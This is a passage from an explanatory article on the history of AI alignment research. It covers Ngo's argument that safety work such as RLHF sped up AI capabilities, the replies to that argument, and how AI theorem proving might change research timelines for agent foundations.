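Work on agent foundations continues in smaller groups and among independent researchers. Ngo thinks Garrabrant, Demski and Dalrymple are among those making important progress. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague studies agents composed of other agents. A commenter on *What Just Happened* estimated that the group had received about $2 million, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more recently from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A member of the group said it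 had struggled to raise money and keep staff from 2023 to 2025 but was growing reasonably fast in 2026. Ngo relies partly on money he earned at OpenAI.

### Did safety research speed up AI?

In an August 2026 essay, Ngo argues that safety researchers who worked on existing systems greatly accelerated the development of those systems. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model then trains to score well with that network. Christiano and his colleagues Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI whose work people could not check unaided, but Ngo thinks the later steps hardly happened.

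RLHF did make language models much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who rated its models preferred answers from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from a 175-billion-weight model that had only learned from examples. This comparison may overstate the benefit of RLHF, since the small model had been trained to please those same raters. ChatGPT then combined RLHF with a question-and-answer format from an earlier project, which some safety researchers had joined because they thought a model that could look things up might be more honest.

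Ngo finds the same pattern elsewhere. At OpenAI, Amodei argued for larger models partly on the grounds that safety research needed a model that could discuss human values. Irving moved to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model, and then led work on adding RLHF. The first paper from Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded, presented a general assistant as a way to study alignment, so the company had to build the assistant first.

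Christiano has defended his work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had learned from good examples of conversation instead. He also argues that holding back would have created an overhang, where easy improvements go untried while chips get better and money accumulates, so that someone can eventually combine them all and cause a sudden jump. Ngo replies that people used this argument to justify speeding up whichever ingredient they were working on, and assumed that some other ingredient would keep progress slow. If they speed up algorithms, investment and public interest together, very little is left to keep progress slow.

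There is strong evidence that safety researchers contributed to ChatGPT and its rivals, but nobody can say with much confidence how much later these systems would have appeared without their work. Ngo is not sure that faster progress has been bad for the world. He is more confident that a community that did the opposite of what it intended should not be trusted with great power until it has faced up to this.

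The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that many of Ngo's examples seemed right, and that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in hindsight. But he thought Ngo had neglected the benefits. For instance, language models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor, which other kinds of AI might not have done. He also defended starting with simple methods. Researchers who got good results from having two AIs debate a question before a human judge would need to have studied RLHF to know whether the debate had helped or the judge's ratings alone explained the results. And because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment problems, he saw no way to fix them without making the product more valuable. Ngo agreed that several things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck.

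The member of ACS gave a different reply. Early in 2023 the group had discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out intermediate steps, and had decided not to publish any of them. It worked on theory instead, and got almost no credit for withholding the ideas because outsiders couldn't see that it had done so. Its members might have become richer and better known if they had published. He thought few people could resist such incentives for long, and most would gradually come to believe that the rewarding work was also the right work.

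Ngo mainly criticises people who trained models and made them more useful. He praises Olah's early interpretability research and experiments by others that tried to explain surprising behaviour in language models, so he is not arguing against analysing trained networks in general. But analysis can also speed up AI. For example, von Oswald and colleagues studied small transformers and ended up with a new layer for language models. Dai has long warned that theoretical work can speed up AI too.

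### AI that proves theorems

AI may now change the argument about timing. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

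When Shah and Demski discussed timing, people had to find every proof in agent foundations themselves. Suppose a theory of agency needs another 20 years of human work, and AI becomes able to find the proofs almost instantly. That would leave 4 years of work if finding proofs makes up 80% of the total, and 16 years if it makes up only 20%.

The share probably differs between research programmes. Kosoy's has more open problems than people to work on them, so it could benefit a great deal from AI. Logical induction depended more on choosing the right definition. AI might have quickly derived the properties that follow from it, but Garrabrant and colleagues first had to think of describing a reasoner as a market.

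A proof checker can't be used to find out whether a definition is a good one. A commenter on Dewey's essay compared HRAD to temporal logic, which engineers use to state what they want from programs that share data. Engineers might require that two programs never change the same file at once. A system in which no program ever changes any file would meet that requirement, so they also have to require that every program eventually gets its turn. The good regulator theorem's definition of a model is too easy to satisfy in the same way.

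Proofs that take little effort to produce can still help people reject bad definitions. Demski and Garrabrant needed a careful argument to show that a plausible agent would take $5 instead of $10. An AI might find such a flaw within hours of someone proposing a new decision theory. Moshkovitz's comment suggests that AI can supply new ideas as well as long calculations. But the Unique Games Conjecture was already a precise statement with a definite answer, while researchers still disagree about what a theory of agency should say. The head of Anthropic's team thinks AI speeds up work much less when nobody can easily check the result.

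Even a correct theorem about a well-chosen ideal would not answer Shah's objection that a theorem has to apply to the system people actually build. AI might help by proving theorems with more realistic assumptions, such as that agents are good at some tasks and bad at others. Engineers would still have to measure whether a particular network meets those assumptions.

AI also speeds up the research that theorists are trying to keep ahead of. If a theory is 20 years away and dangerous AI is 10, making both kinds of research four times as fast puts the theory 5 years away and dangerous AI 2.5, so the theory still arrives too late. For the theory to arrive first, work on it would have to speed up more than twice as much as the rest of AI research. Ngo doubts that developers can achieve this by automating alignment research, because it requires skills very similar to those needed to make AI more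 capable.
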